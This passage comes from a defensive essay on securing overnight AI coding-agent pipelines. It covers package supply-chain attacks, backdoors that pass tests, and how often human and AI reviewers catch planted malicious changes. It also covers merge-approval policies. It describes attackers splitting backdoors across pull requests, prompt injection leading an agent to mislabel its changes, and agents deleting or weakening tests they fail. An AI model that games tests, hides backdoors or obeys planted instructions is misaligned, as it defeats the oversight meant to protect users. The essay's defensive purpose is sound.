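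Help Net Security's *Zero-click RCE vulnerability hit four major AI coding agents, two remain unpatched* (2026) reports that AIR found the flaw in May and told the vendors in June. Anthropic fixed it in Claude Code 2.1.179 and OpenAI in Codex 0.146.0. Microsoft had released no fix for Copilot when AIR published, and Google had retired Gemini CLI without fixing the flaw. ilSoftware.it's *Plugin4Shell, falla zero-click negli agenti AI* adds GitHub's reply that its own platform blocks the misleading names the attack relies on. AIR answers that Copilot also accepts plugins from other hosts.

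A marketplace can't fully fix this, because the agent decides what to run after the download. The simplest remedy for the invoicing company is to put the few plugins it needs into the saved image that every sandbox starts from. When the company builds the image, a small program can calculate each plugin's fingerprint, compare it with the fingerprint of the reviewed version, and stop the build if they differ. If automatic updates are off, the plugins stay the same until someone builds a new image.

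### Lockfiles, mirrors and approvals

Ordinary packages can be checked the same way. A lockfile records the exact version of every package in a project, including the indirect ones. It can also store a checksum for each package, which is a fingerprint like the one in git, so that the package manager rejects any file that doesn't match. A company can also keep its own store of packages, called a private mirror, for agents to use instead of the public registry.

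| Practice | What it stops | What gets past it | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lockfile with checksums | Unplanned updates, and files altered after someone approved them | A malicious version that the agent adds to the lockfile itself | Somebody has to schedule updates |
| Private mirror | Invented names, and any package the company hasn't accepted | A malicious version that the company copies in | A server to maintain, and delays for new packages |
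| Disabled install scripts | Code that runs during installation | Code that runs when the program first uses the package | Some packages fail and need exceptions |
| Human approval for new dependencies | Invented, misspelt and unnecessary packages | Bad versions of packages already approved | Some tasks wait until morning |
| Waiting period | Attacks that somebody discovers quickly | Attacks that stay hidden for longer | Late updates, including security fixes |

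A lockfile protects an overnight build only if the agent can't change it unchecked. When a build fails, an agent will often try a newer version of some package, which is sensible but can let in a bad version. The company can let agents install freely from the lockfile but check any change to the file against the mirror's rules.

Pinning a package's checksum is safer than pinning only its version number. Until recently, someone with a stolen token could add a new file to an old release on PyPI, and a project that had pinned only the version number might have downloaded it. Willison (2026) notes that PyPI now rejects new files for releases more than 14 days old. This removes most of the risk for Python projects, and checksums protect against files added during the first 14 days.

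Disabling install scripts takes little effort and is worth doing, but it wouldn't have stopped the LiteLLM attack. The second malicious version used a file that Python runs whenever it starts, not an install script. A malicious package can also run its code during tests, which is another reason to keep them in a sandbox.

If the mirror copies a malicious version in the two and a half hours before PyPI blocks it, the copy stays there after PyPI deletes the original. Someone has to remove withdrawn versions from the mirror, preferably with a program that compares it with the registry every hour. However, the mirror's log shows within minutes which tasks installed the package.

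Approval works best when it is rare, and nobody will think hard about all 259 packages that one command installs. The company can more realistically require approval only for packages the agent requests by name, and have the mirror apply automatic rules to the rest, such as refusing any package less than 90 days old. Perhaps two of the company's 40 tasks a night would need a new package, and those two would wait until morning. The reviewer should then ask whether the product needs the package at all, since an agent can write simple functions itself, such as counting 14 days from a date, in a few lines of code.

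### How long to wait before accepting a new version

A waiting period, or cooldown, means refusing to install any version until it has been public for a set number of days, in the hope that someone else spots an attack first. PyPI recommended this after the LiteLLM attack, and Willison has called it "our best defense right now".

We can test the idea on three cases. PyPI blocked the malicious LiteLLM version after 2 hours 32 minutes. It blocked the Telnyx version after 3 hours 42 minutes, according to lilMONSTER, and Cursor removed the Claude Code extension after about 11 hours. Time until removal is a safer measure than time until discovery, because a company may miss a warning, especially when attackers try to bury it. The last column of the table assumes that two urgent security fixes a month affect the invoicing company, and that the company makes no exceptions for them.

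| Waiting period | LiteLLM | Telnyx | Claude Code extension | Combined delay to urgent fixes each month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Exposed | Exposed | Exposed | 0 days |
| 1 day | Avoided | Avoided | Avoided | 2 days |
| 3 days | Avoided | Avoided | Avoided | 6 days |
| 7 days | Avoided | Avoided | Avoided | 14 days |
| 14 days | Avoided | Avoided | Avoided | 28 days |

A one-day wait would have been enough in every case, and also for Cline's compromised version, which was available for about eight hours. These cases therefore support having a waiting period, but they give no basis for choosing between one day and 14. The sample also favors waiting periods because it leaves out attacks that nobody has found yet. The XZ Utils backdoor was in published versions for about five weeks in 2024, so a 14-day wait would have let it through.

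An objection to holding back new versions, noted in the table's last column, is that they often fix vulnerabilities. Once a fix is public, attackers can study it to find the flaw. For example, a team that held back every update to its coding agents would have kept the Plugin4Shell flaw. Thoughtworks, a software consultancy, recommends a short review window for new versions, with a fast-track lane for urgent, verified patches.

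Urgent fixes need to be verified because an attacker can label a malicious version as one. TeamPCP controlled maintainers' accounts, so a notice from those accounts would not have proved that a fix was genuine. The invoicing company could require both a security advisory from someone other than the package's publisher and an employee's approval. A fix that appears at 22:30 would then wait until about 09:00. If attackers are already exploiting the flaw it fixes, the company should wake someone up.

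A harder objection is that if every company waited seven days, an attack detectable only in use would go unnoticed for those seven days and then reach everyone at once. Part of the answer is that customers aren't the only ones who find attacks. PyPI works with outside researchers who regularly scan packages for malware, and StepSecurity's monitoring flagged Cline's bad release after 14 minutes. Many people also won't wait, judging by the 40–50% of LiteLLM installs that specified no version.

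But the LiteLLM compromise was discovered because it crashed a machine on which the package had been installed, and such discoveries will become rarer as more companies wait to install new versions. A company that wants to help can install new versions early in a sandbox with fake credentials, record which addresses they contact, and report anything odd. This takes some machine time and puts no customer at risk.

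A seven-day wait seems reasonable for the invoicing company. It leaves time to catch an attack published on a Friday night, and with a working fast lane the extra days mostly delay new features that its customers won't miss. The same rule should cover the coding agents, their plugins and the developers' editors. The mirror, or whatever else supplies the files, should enforce the wait, because an agent stuck on a broken build at 03:00 may change a rule that is only a line in the project's settings.

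## Checking changes with people, AI reviewers and scanners

When an agent's branch leaves the sandbox, the invoicing company has to check whether the branch's 200 lines do anything the task didn't call for. It can use tests, scanners, AI reviewers and people, but all of them find mistakes more easily than backdoors.

### Why a backdoor passes the tests

A test gives the program an input and compares the result with the expected one. Suppose a change to the login page makes it accept any password for one particular eight-digit customer number. The company's tests try a correct password, a wrong one and a locked account, and they all pass because the page works properly for every other customer. There are 100 million eight-digit numbers, so a million attempts with random numbers would have about a 1% chance of including the right one. More tests of the same kind would barely improve those odds,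 so passing tests are weak evidence that the program has no such backdoor.

Fuzzing, another kind of testing, does much better. A fuzzer feeds a program huge numbers of generated inputs and watches for odd behaviour, without needing the correct output for each. Many fuzzers also record which parts of the program each input reaches and then vary the promising inputs, which makes the search more efficient than chance. *Not In My Git Yard* (2026) describes Lily, a fuzzer for catching backdoors. The researchers tested it on 63 backdoored changes and releases, some from real attacks and some synthetic. Lily detected the backdoor in 90% of runs on single changes and 83% of runs on whole releases. It found every backdoor at least once in 20 runs.

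Those results depend on a harness, a small program that passes the generated inputs to the right part of the software. Where the harness was old and basic, detection on releases fell as low as 39%. The programs in the trial included well-known file-handling libraries with mature harnesses, but the invoicing company would probably have to write its own. It would do well to start with harnesses for the login page and the code that reads files customers upload.

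A security scanner usually reads code without running it and looks for patterns known to be dangerous, such as a customer's text going straight into a database command. *Guiding AI to Fix Its Own Flaws* (2025) used CodeQL, a widely used scanner, and describes it as effective on many common flaws but unable to catch those that appear only under specific conditions while the program runs. A login backdoor triggered by one customer number is such a flaw. The scanner would also find only a comparison between two numbers, which an invoicing program makes in hundreds of places for good reasons. Because the study relied on CodeQL to identify flaws, its results can't show what share of them CodeQL misses.

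Scanners are still worth running on every change because they are quick, give the same result each time, and aren't vulnerable to prompt injection from text planted in a pull request.

Someone who reads the change can ask why the login page mentions one customer at all. A human maintainer also stopped the malicious pull request in the UK AI Security Institute incident by refusing it. But people ask such questions much less often than one would hope.

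### How much human reviewers find

Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022), in *Less is More*, asked 150 developers to review a 160-line change that let people register on a website. The researchers had put two vulnerabilities in it. The code wrote users' email addresses and unencrypted passwords to an error log, and it protected stored passwords with MD5, a method that experts have long known to be weak.

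Of the 33 developers who got no special instructions, one found the log flaw (3%) and seven found the weak method (21%). Another 41 heard beforehand that the researchers were interested in security problems, and 46% found the log flaw and 61% the weak method. The remaining developers also got a security checklist, which made no significant further difference, even when it had only seven items, all relevant to this change.

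So a colleague who just "looks over" a change provides very little security. If two uninstructed reviewers worked independently, at least one would find the weak method 38% of the time (1 − 0.79²). A single reviewer given one sentence of instruction did considerably better in half the reading time.

The higher rates are probably optimistic for an overnight build, because nobody had tried to conceal either flaw and the developers had only one change to read. It is harder to pay the same attention to the fortieth change of the morning. On the other hand, the developers didn't know the code, and the company's own staff should find it easier to notice something that doesn't belong.

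### Why reading can't keep up

The earlier estimate of 20 hours to read a night's 8,000 lines assumed 400 lines an hour. That speed is a guess, and a careful search for hidden code could easily be slower:

| Reading speed | Hours per night's changes | Readers needed, at five hours of reading a day |
|---|---|---|
| 800 lines an hour | 10 | 2 |
| 400 lines an hour | 20 | 4 |
| 200 lines an hour | 40 | 8 |

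A company that uses agents to save programmers' time will rarely hire eight people to review the agents' code. In *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a survey of developers who use coding agents, 69% agreed that line-by-line review couldn't keep up with the code agents write. About half found it hard to spot problems in plausible-looking code, and only 21% relied on another developer to review agents' code.

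*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a business-software company whose technology chief had asked them to double their output with AI. Among the 564 developers with at least three active months, the average active developer was opening 44.3 pull requests a month by April 2026, 2.09 times as many as in early 2025. The company's total volume of pull requests grew 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers grew 1.5-fold, so the average load per reviewer roughly doubled.

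The share of pull requests that any person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an automatic AI review rose from about 19% to 84%. The share where a person wrote at least one comment fell from about 39% to 21%, while the share approved without a comment stayed at about half. The median reviewer kept writing comments in about three reviews a month and handled the extra work by approving twice as many changes without comment. A reviewer may read a change carefully and still leave no comment, but it seems more likely that people have a fairly fixed amount of attention for this work and had already used it up.

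He and colleagues found no rise in the share of changes that the team later had to undo, and take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. That is reasonable for ordinary faults, but it is almost no evidence about backdoors, because a team undoes a change only after noticing a problem with it.

*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) found that more than half of merged agent pull requests in public projects had no human review in mid-2025. By early 2026, that share had fallen towards 14%, the usual level for people's own pull requests. But for 40.1% of agent pull requests, the only person who looked was the developer who had set the agent to work. Agents' changes get more independent review than people's do if that developer counts as an independent reviewer, and less if not. When checking for backdoors, it seems safer not to count them,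 because someone who wrote the task and wants it finished is less likely to question the result.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined open-source projects from AI developers and larger organisations, counting only reviews by someone other than the author. About 80% of pull requests without signs of AI got such a review. The rate for AI pull requests was typically 8.1 percentage points lower, but this gap disappears after adjusting for who contributed them. People who ran fleets of agents, the closest match to an overnight build, had the lowest rate, at times below 30%. Their rate was already only about 50% in early 2024, before agents were in common use.

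Reviewers seem to take more care when a change is visibly about security. *Security in the Age of AI Teammates* identified 1,293 security-related pull requests from agents, about 4% of its dataset, mostly for supporting work such as tests, configuration and better error handling. Maintainers took longer to review these and merged a smaller share of them than of other agent pull requests. But rejection was more closely associated with complicated changes and wordy descriptions than with security topics. The sample also came from searching titles and descriptions for security terms, so it would have missed a change that alters the login page under the title "tidy customer form". A busy reviewer might not give such a change extra care either. The company should therefore use the files a change touches, not the agent's description, to decide whether it needs a closer look.

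### How AI reviewers work

An AI reviewer is a language model that reads a proposed change and comments on it. Current products often use several agents for each change. In Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code*, agents search for bugs in parallel, check their findings to remove false alarms, and rank the rest by severity. The developer sees one summary and a comment beside each problem. Larger changes get more agents. An average review takes about 20 minutes and costs $15–25, so the invoicing company would pay $600–1,000 a night for 40 changes.

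Anthropic reports that 54% of its pull requests now get substantive comments, up from 16% before it used its AI review system, and that its engineers mark fewer than 1% of the findings as wrong. In one case the system flagged a one-line change that would have broken a service's login, which the engineer said they would have missed. These figures come from the vendor and count comments, so they don't show what share of the flaws the system found. Anthropic also leaves approval to a person, but in an overnight build nobody is there to approve changes.

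AI reviewers' scores in independent tests vary widely depending on what they have to find. In *Code Review Agent Benchmark*, Zhang, Ruan and colleagues (2026) took 234 problems that human reviewers had raised in 184 real pull requests and turned each into an automatic test. An AI reviewer commented on the original change, a coding agent revised the code to follow the comments, and the reviewer got credit if the revised code passed. The measure is strict because a reviewer that spots the right problem but suggests a different fix can fail. Most of the problems also concerned how people wanted the code written. The researchers judged 84% of a sample of 92 AI comments useful, so the reviewers were often noticing other things that mattered.

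*CyberDual* (2026) is closer to the invoicing company's question. In it, AI agents planted attacks in real software projects, other AI agents reviewed the code, and the researchers checked whether each attack still worked after the review. *PRWeaver* (2026) tests a harder case, in which the attacker spreads a malicious change over several pull requests. Grabowski, Strzaliński and colleagues gave agents the compiled program without its source code in *We hid backdoors in ~40 MB binaries and asked AI + Ghidra* (2026).

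| Test | What the AI reviewer had to find | Share found |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Problems that human reviewers had raised | 20–32% |
| *CyberDual* | Attacks planted in source code | 85–91% |
| *PRWeaver* | Malicious changes spread over several pull requests | 51–79% |
| Grabowski and colleagues | Backdoors planted in compiled programs | 49% for the best model |

The *CyberDual* result is the most encouraging and comes from the most recent models in the table. Claude Code caught 85% of the attacks with Sonnet 5 and 88% with Opus 4.8, and Codex caught 91% with GPT-6-Sol. As expected, the projects' own tests didn't help.

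A 9% miss rate still gives a patient attacker good odds. If each attempt independently has a 9% chance of getting past the reviewer, the chance that at least one of eight attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.91⁸, or about 53%. The company can protect itself by noticing a failed attempt before another succeeds. But *CyberDual* also found repairs in which the reviewer's report never named the planted code, so an attack can be removed as part of a general improvement without anyone learning of it. Reviewers also missed attacks in lines they hadn't read, so the company should check the log to confirm that its reviewer opened every changed file.

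The *PRWeaver* detection rates come from smaller or older models, and current ones may do better. Detection fell by 4 to 11 percentage points when the reviewer couldn't see the project's history, and the direction of that result is more useful than the exact figures. A reviewer that sees each of the night's 40 changes in isolation also lacks that history.

### False alarms

Grabowski and colleagues added backdoors to open-source network programs and asked agents to find them with standard analysis tools. The backdoors weren't well hidden, and the researchers thought a skilled person would find them relatively easily. Claude Opus 4.6 found 49% of them. Across the models tested, 28% of checks on clean programs produced a false report.

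In one failure, Opus 4.6 found the exact function that ran a system command in a program that assigns network addresses. It decided that this was normal because the real program does run scripts. It never checked where the command came from, which was a message that any device on the network could send.

Quesma's *Can AI find backdoors in raw machine code?* gives later results from the same benchmark. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 49% with 17% false alarms, and GPT-5.2-Codex at its highest setting scored 46% with none. The benchmark has only 33 tasks, so seeing no false alarms suggests little more than that they are rare. The results include no model newer than GPT-5.4.

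The invoicing company builds one release a night, so a check on the finished file with a 17% false-alarm rate would hold back a clean release about every six nights. A team could tolerate that if someone investigated each alarm. If the check ran on 40 separate changes a night at the same rate, it would raise about seven false alarms every night, and people would soon stop reading them.

It is also uncertain how well detection rates on human code carry over to agents' code. Many automatic detectors learned from flaws that people wrote, and *LLMVul* (2026), a collection of AI-written functions from real projects, lists as an open question whether such detectors work as well on AI-written code. For now, a detector's score on human code is at best a rough guide to how well it finds flaws in agents' code.

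Prompt injection can also work on an AI reviewer, as it did on the model that summarised the pull request in NVIDIA's experiment. The reviewer should therefore get the original task from the company's queue, treat the agent's description and code comments as untrusted, and have no credentials.

### When two reviewers miss the same things

Suppose an AI reviewer misses 30% of bad changes, and the company adds a second that also misses 30%. If their errors are independent, both miss the same change 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% of the time. If they fail on exactly the same changes, both miss 30%, and the second reviewer has added only cost. In between, the joint miss rate is

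0.3² + ρ × 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.09 + 0.21ρ,

where ρ is the correlation between the two reviewers' misses, from 0 for independent errors to 1 for identical ones. With a correlation of 0.5, they would jointly miss 19.5%.

The 9% also assumes that an objection from either reviewer stops the change. If both must object to stop a change, two independent reviewers catch only 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% of bad changes and miss 51%, which is worse than using one reviewer. Letting either reviewer stop a change causes more false alarms. If each wrongly objects to 5% of good changes, together they block up to 10%, or about four of the night's 40.

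When the writer and the reviewer run on the same model, their mistakes are likely to be strongly correlated. They learned from the same text, so they have the same gaps. If the writing agent leaves an export function open without a login, a reviewer running on the same model will probably accept it. A planted paragraph that works on one copy has a good chance of working on the other. And if somebody had poisoned the model to write unsafe code when it sees a trigger, the reviewer might have learned to overlook that code.

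Zietsman (2026), in *The Specification as Quality Gate*, adds that a reviewer without a separate statement of what the code should do can only compare the code with itself. In his small experiments, Claude found five textbook bugs every time, but results were much less consistent for bugs that broke a profession's rules. When he swapped the figures for jet and piston aircraft in a program that calculates fuel reserves, Claude stated in all five runs that the swapped figures were the official ones. Gemini caught the swap every time. But all four models in the panel missed a broken medical-coding rule in every run, so adding a reviewer from another company won't catch every bug. Checks written beforehand caught everything, but they had an unfair advantage because Zietsman knew where the bugs were when he wrote the checks.

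Larger studies also find that models' errors are correlated. According to *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), the correlation is stronger for accurate models and for models from the same developer. In Song's summary of that research in *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026), two models on one leaderboard chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time when both got a question wrong. The questions were largely multiple-choice, so this figure can't be used directly in the formula above. Still, the research suggests that better models won't eliminate the problem.

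Zhang and colleagues' results allow a more direct check. Their four AI reviewers found 32.1%, 24.8%, 23.1% and 20.1% of the problems. If their misses had been independent, together they would have found 1 − 0.679 × 0.752 × 0.769 × 0.799, or about 69%, but they found 41.5%. Adding the other three to the best reviewer therefore brought only about a quarter of the improvement expected from independent misses. Part of the reason may be that some problems are hard for any AI reviewer, but whatever the cause, the company gains less from the extra reviewers.

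Song tested adding a reviewer from a different developer, using 150 errors planted in 30 pieces of work by Claude Opus 4.6 (code, tutorials and presentation scripts). Two separate reviews by Opus 4.6 found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by Opus 4.6 and one by a different model found 56.7%. Two reviews by the same model also overlapped more (52.2%) than reviews by different models (37–46%).

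That fits the theory, but the experiment supports it only weakly. The mixed pair did not do significantly better than two reviews by the strongest outside model, so the gain may have come from using a better reviewer rather than a different one. A cheap outside model did no better than the original. None of the errors in the experiment was a backdoor, and Song discloses that the records for the same-model reviews lack the raw output and that he excluded one run because he couldn't confirm where its text came from.

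On this evidence, a company should use a strong reviewer model from a different developer than the model that wrote the code, but expect the pair in the example to have a miss rate closer to 20% than 9%. It should also give the reviewer, with every change, a written list of the rules that no model could have learned from public text, such as "only a customer's own administrator may export invoices". Combining different methods probably helps more than adding models. A fuzzer's results don't depend on whether code looks normal, as a language model's can, but there seems to be no good measurement of how often the two miss the same problems.

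### An order for the checks, and what should stop a change

The cheapest checks should come first, and they shouldn't depend on anybody's judgement. A small program without a language model can look at what each change touches and hold it if it finds any of the following:

| What the change contains | Possible innocent reason | Why it needs a closer look |
|---|---|---|
| A new network call | The reminder feature has to reach the mail server | It could send customers' data out or bring commands in |
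| Changes to login or permission code | The task asked for a password reset | It could add another way in |
| Encoded data, which a person can't read directly | A logo or a certificate | It could contain code that no reviewer has seen |
| Code that starts another program | The product makes PDF files | A stranger might be able to choose the command |
| Edits to existing tests | The task changed what the product should do | The agent may have weakened a test it couldn't pass |
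| Edits to build files | A new package needs a setting | It could change the release without changing the product's source |

A fixed rule suits these cases because it only has to detect them, whereas a model can find reasons to dismiss them, as Opus 4.6 did with the system command. The rule will miss some forms, so the company should also compare how the product behaves in the sandbox before and after the change. If the new version contacts an address or opens a file that the old one didn't, the company should hold the change then too.

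Next, the company should run the tests in a sandbox without credentials. It should use the previous night's tests, from a copy that the agent can't edit, along with any new tests the agent wrote. Otherwise an agent could get past a test it keeps failing by deleting it. Scanners can run at the same time, and the company should always block a change if the code contains a working password or key.

The AI reviewer then gets the task, the company's written rules and the code. Asking it to list everything the change does that the task doesn't need is more useful than asking whether the change is good, which invites a general verdict. Anything on that list is, by definition, an unauthorised addition. For the reminder email, the list should be empty. If it includes "accepts any password for one customer number", the change doesn't ship, regardless of the test results.

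At about 05:00, after the last merge, the reviewer should look at the whole difference between yesterday's release and tonight's. This is the check that could connect the invoice export in change 12 with the mobile access in change 31. The fuzzer can spend the remaining hour on the login page and file uploads.

Suppose the fixed rules hold six of the 40 changes and the AI reviewer holds another two. Those eight contain about 1,600 lines, which one person can read in four hours at the assumed speed. The company should tell that person why each change was held and explicitly ask them to look for security problems, because a one-sentence instruction to do so made a big difference among the developers Braz and colleagues studied. If the rules held 25 changes a night, the person would probably start approving them unread. The company could then narrow the rules, for instance by allowing calls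 to a mail server that the product already uses.

When a change is held for a security reason, the agent that wrote it shouldn't be free to keep revising it until the objections stop. Revising until a test passes is sensible, because a person decided in advance what passing means. But with an AI reviewer that misses 9% of attacks, each new version of an attack is another chance for it to be missed, and by the eighth version the odds that one has got through are about even. The held change and the log of what the agent read before writing it should both stay exactly as they are until somebody has read them.

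## Deciding which changes may merge without a human reader

The invoicing company's checks hold about eight of a night's 40 changes for a person to read. The rest have passed, and the company has to decide whether passing is enough to merge them without a human reader. Companies that build software with agents disagree about this. At StrongDM nobody reads any of the code, while at Abnormal, a security company, a person approves every change to the live product. At Anthropic, it depends on the risk of each change.

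### StrongDM's hidden scenarios

StrongDM also forbids people from writing code. If agents write the tests too, an agent can pass by writing a test that checks nothing. In *How StrongDM's AI team build serious software*, Willison (2026) explains how the company tries to prevent this.

StrongDM relies on scenarios, which are stories that follow a user from start to finish, such as a new employee asking for access to a shared folder and getting it. It often stores these outside the code base, where the coding agents can't see them, so the agents can't write code just to pass them.

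StrongDM's product manages people's permissions in other companies' services, so agents built working copies of six of those services, including Slack, Google Drive and the login service Okta. Simulated users can run thousands of scenarios an hour against the copies without reaching the real services' usage limits. StrongDM then estimates the fraction of all runs that would probably satisfy the user, which it calls "satisfaction".

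Satisfaction is a poor measure of backdoors. A login that accepts any password for one customer number would pass both the scenarios and ordinary tests, because neither is likely to try a wrong password for that number. If 40,000 runs a night each tried a wrong password for a random eight-digit number, the chance that any of them would try the backdoored number would be 0.04% a night. If one did, the score would fall by only one part in 40,000, so someone would have to look at the individual failure to find the backdoor.

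The copied services could reveal more than the score does. If the test environment has only six services, an attempt to contact a seventh is obvious, and each copy can record which permissions the product changed. Comparing those records with what the scenario called for would expose a backdoor that sends data out or creates an extra account during the test, but not one that does nothing until a certain date or command.

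The invoicing company can easily copy the idea by hiding from its agents the tests that check whether the software refuses improper requests, such as one customer's request for another's invoice. Hidden tests wouldn't justify merging changes to the login page without a human reader.

### What a person's approval is worth

Abnormal uses a system called Nora to turn customers' bug reports into pull requests. In September 2026, a support engineer reported at 08:48 that a customer's searches of a security dashboard returned no results. Nora suggested three fixes by 09:02, and at 12:29 it posted a plan that listed the two files to change and what to leave alone. A coding agent wrote the fix in under eight minutes. The on-call engineer approved it at 12:40 and a second engineer approved it at 13:34. The fix merged a minute later.

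A person approves Nora's plan before the agent writes any code. This helps against backdoors because, if the plan covers two files, a change to a third would stand out. But the first approval of the code came only 11 minutes after the plan, and the agent spent some of that time writing, so the reviewer had less than 11 minutes to read it. That may be enough for a small fix to two files, but at 400 lines an hour, a typical 200-line change at the invoicing company would take half an hour to read.

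Abnormal also found that requiring approval doesn't ensure that anyone reads a change. Most pull requests that an automatic rule had asked for never got a human review. Of those a person had asked for, 55% merged when someone was named as responsible and 28% when nobody was. The unread changes stayed out of the product, which is safer than shipping them unread.

Nora merged 100 pull requests in September, its busiest month, and more than 160 engineers have approved its work since April. The invoicing company would produce 100 changes in two and a half nights, so it can't adopt Abnormal's rule without hiring readers or making far fewer changes.

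Sentry's *We have a Slopware Factory* shows how little an approval can involve. The writer asked Junior, the company's in-house agent, to remove an experimental feature, glanced at the code, clicked Approve and turned on auto-merge, expecting CI to find any bugs. The job took five minutes of the writer's time and cost $1.32.

Removing an unused feature was probably low-risk, and the approval satisfied Sentry's rule for that service, which allows self-review. But in the record, this approval looks the same as one given after an hour's reading. Someone judging a pipeline can compare the size of each change with the time between the agent's last edit and the approval, because people who regularly approve 200 lines in a minute aren't reading them.

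### Anthropic's risk levels

At Anthropic, Claude writes about 90% of the code of Claude Code. Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How the Claude Code team does code review*, argue that asking whether a person read a change is an imprecise way of asking what could go wrong with it and which check would catch that. Every change goes through tests, an AI search for bugs and a separate AI security review, and unresolved findings block the merge. An automatic classifier then reads the change and sets how many people must approve it. @IT's *「まだPRで疲弊してるの？」* lists the levels:

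| Risk | Examples | Human approvals |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Documentation, wording, internal features, additions behind a switch | None, if the automatic checks pass |
| Medium | Ordinary product changes, the automatic updater, the agent's built-in instructions | One |
| High | The most dangerous code, and a few cases that always need two people | Two |

A second classifier can request another human reviewer even if the level requires none. Some parts of the code, including billing and CI files, always need a human reviewer, and an agent's approval never counts as a person's, according to *Claude Reviewing Claude* (paddo, 2026). The team wants most changes to merge with at most one person involved, who can be the author, which would leave many changes with no independent human reader.

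From June to September 2026, the team's merged pull requests more than doubled, while the share it had to revert, or undo, fell by more than 40%. The Tech Portal points out that nobody outside the company has checked these figures. If they are right, review has probably kept up with ordinary faults. The number of reverts may still have risen, since doubling the merges and cutting the revert rate by 40% would give 2 × 0.6 = 1.2 times as many reverts.

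The revert rate provides almost no evidence about backdoors, because a team that merged ten and noticed none would have the same rate as a team that merged none. Anthropic's daily test of its AI reviewer has a similar gap. It uses past changes that caused incidents or needed reverting, so somebody had noticed the fault in each. To find out whether its reviewer catches hidden logins, a company has to add some harmless ones to the test.

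One internal pull request at Anthropic went through more than 50 rounds of review and correction in one night. When engineers traced the code that the reviewer kept flagging, they found that about 59% of it had been there since the first review, so the reviewer had been finding old problems a few at a time. paddo reports that it now stops after three rounds and asks the author to rethink the change. The team's new rules for repeat reviews raised the share of internal pull requests that pass after one round from 65% to 78%. That saves time, but it doesn't show that the first review finds more. If a reviewer can overlook so much the first time, one clean review is weak evidence that a change is safe to merge without a human reading it.

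All the AI reviewers in this process run on Claude, so they may share blind spots. In paddo's projects, a model from a different AI developer found a serious bug in 29 of 51 reviews of code that Claude had already reviewed. As paddo concedes, some of those bugs were new, because the code had changed between the two reviews.

The team has no circuit breaker, a control that would automatically require more human approvals when reverts or incidents rise. Its engineers want one before they let more changes merge without a human reader. Nobody on the team keeps a complete mental model of Claude Code. The team thinks nobody needs one (InfoQ, *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code*, 2026), because Claude can write an explanation of any part in minutes. An explanation may be enough for fixing a bug, but it helps less with noticing a line that doesn't belong.

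### Claude Ship, step by step

When Anthropic introduced its AI reviewer to customers in March 2026, it described approval as "still a human call". On 23 November it launched Claude Ship, which can approve changes itself. Other companies were already doing this internally. At Cloudflare, for example, up to seven specialised AI reviewers check a change, and the system approves clean code and blocks code with serious problems.

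If a developer at the invoicing company used Claude Ship for the reminder emails, the change would go through these steps:

1. The developer types a command, `/ship`, and Claude opens a pull request in the developer's name. Osmani (2026), in *A practical guide to shipping with Claude Code*, notes that the command won't commit, or save into the change, any pending edits to files that set rules for agents or whose names suggest they contain secrets.
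2. Code Review, the only one of the three agents that has left beta, looks for problems and posts its findings. The team can choose a quick, standard or deep review.
3. PR Steward fixes failing tests, conflicts with other changes, and problems that reviewers raised. After each edit it posts what it changed and how to undo it. It can't approve or merge anything.
4. Claude Approvals reads a policy file that the team has written in ordinary language and stored with the code. It approves the change if the policy allows that, and otherwise asks for a person.
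5. GitHub's auto-merge accepts the change.

With a permissive policy, a change can reach the main code without any human involvement. ITPro's *Anthropic's new Claude Ship service hands the reins to agents* quotes Anthropic's warning that the product "may miss bugs, security vulnerabilities, or other issues".

Anthropic recommends that most customers start in observe-only mode. Spargo's *Anthropic launches Claude Ship to let AI agents approve code* says that in this mode Claude Approvals reports what it would have decided but approves nothing. The invoicing company could run it this way for a few weeks while people read a random selection of the changes it would have approved. If they read 300 and find none that they would have held, the true rate of bad approvals could still be about 1% (a standard rule of thumb is three divided by the number checked). At 32 unread changes a night, that would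 be one bad approval about every three nights. The readers could also have missed something, so the test is much better at revealing a bad policy than at confirming that a policy is safe.

### A policy for the invoicing company

Help Net Security's *Claude Ship gives AI a seat on both sides of code review* describes how teams can base approvals on Code Review's findings or on classifiers they write in plain language. Both depend on a language model's judgement. For a product that runs on 3,000 customers' machines, it is safer to start from facts that a simple program can check:

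| Human readers | Files the change touches | Powers the change adds |
|---|---|---|
| None | Help text, translations, page layout, reminders, printed reports | None |
| One | Invoice totals, database queries, file uploads, the list of packages, and any file not mentioned here | Contacting a new address, or reading customer data that the feature didn't use before |
| Two | Login and permissions, the updater, build and CI files, the agents' instructions, this policy | Starting another program, or letting anyone reach a function without logging in |

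A change goes in the strictest row that applies to any part of it. The reminder emails touch only the reminder feature and use due dates, customer addresses and a mail server that the feature already uses, so they can merge unread. If the same pull request also changes one line of the login page, all of it waits for two readers. The function in change 12 that exports every invoice without a login would also wait for two readers, even if it is in the folder for printed reports.

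Anthropic's table requires only one human reader for changes to the updater. That may be reasonable at Anthropic, where employees use each new version before the public gets it. The invoicing company sends updates straight to customers, and anyone who controls the updater can install anything on customers' machines, so a second reader seems worth the delay.

File locations aren't enough to set a change's level. The login page may use a general function that compares two pieces of text, and an edit to that function could make the page accept a wrong password. The company should treat every file that the login code uses as login code. To detect new powers, a program can list every function that outsiders can reach in the old and new versions, note which ones require a login, and raise the level if the lists differ. It should make the same comparison in the 05:00 check of the whole night's work.

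The agent's description of a change should never lower the change's level. An agent that has obeyed a planted bug report may also obey an instruction to call its work a spelling correction, and an honest agent can be wrong about what its code does. A language model that reads the code is harder to fool, but a comment in the code can still mislead it. The company can use such a model to add readers, as Anthropic's second classifier does, but should never use it to remove them.

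If two of the eight held changes need two readers, people would read ten changes' worth of code, or 2,000 lines, in about five hours. The held changes would miss the 06:00 release and go out the following night.

### Settings that make the human gate real

A policy does nothing if the repository lets a change go around it. A team on GitHub can require a number of approvals before a merge, but Anthropic warns in its training material that GitHub can count a bot's approval towards that number. It recommends requiring approval from "code owners" instead, who are the people a team names as responsible for particular files. The invoicing company needs several settings together:

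| Setting | What could happen without it |
|---|---|
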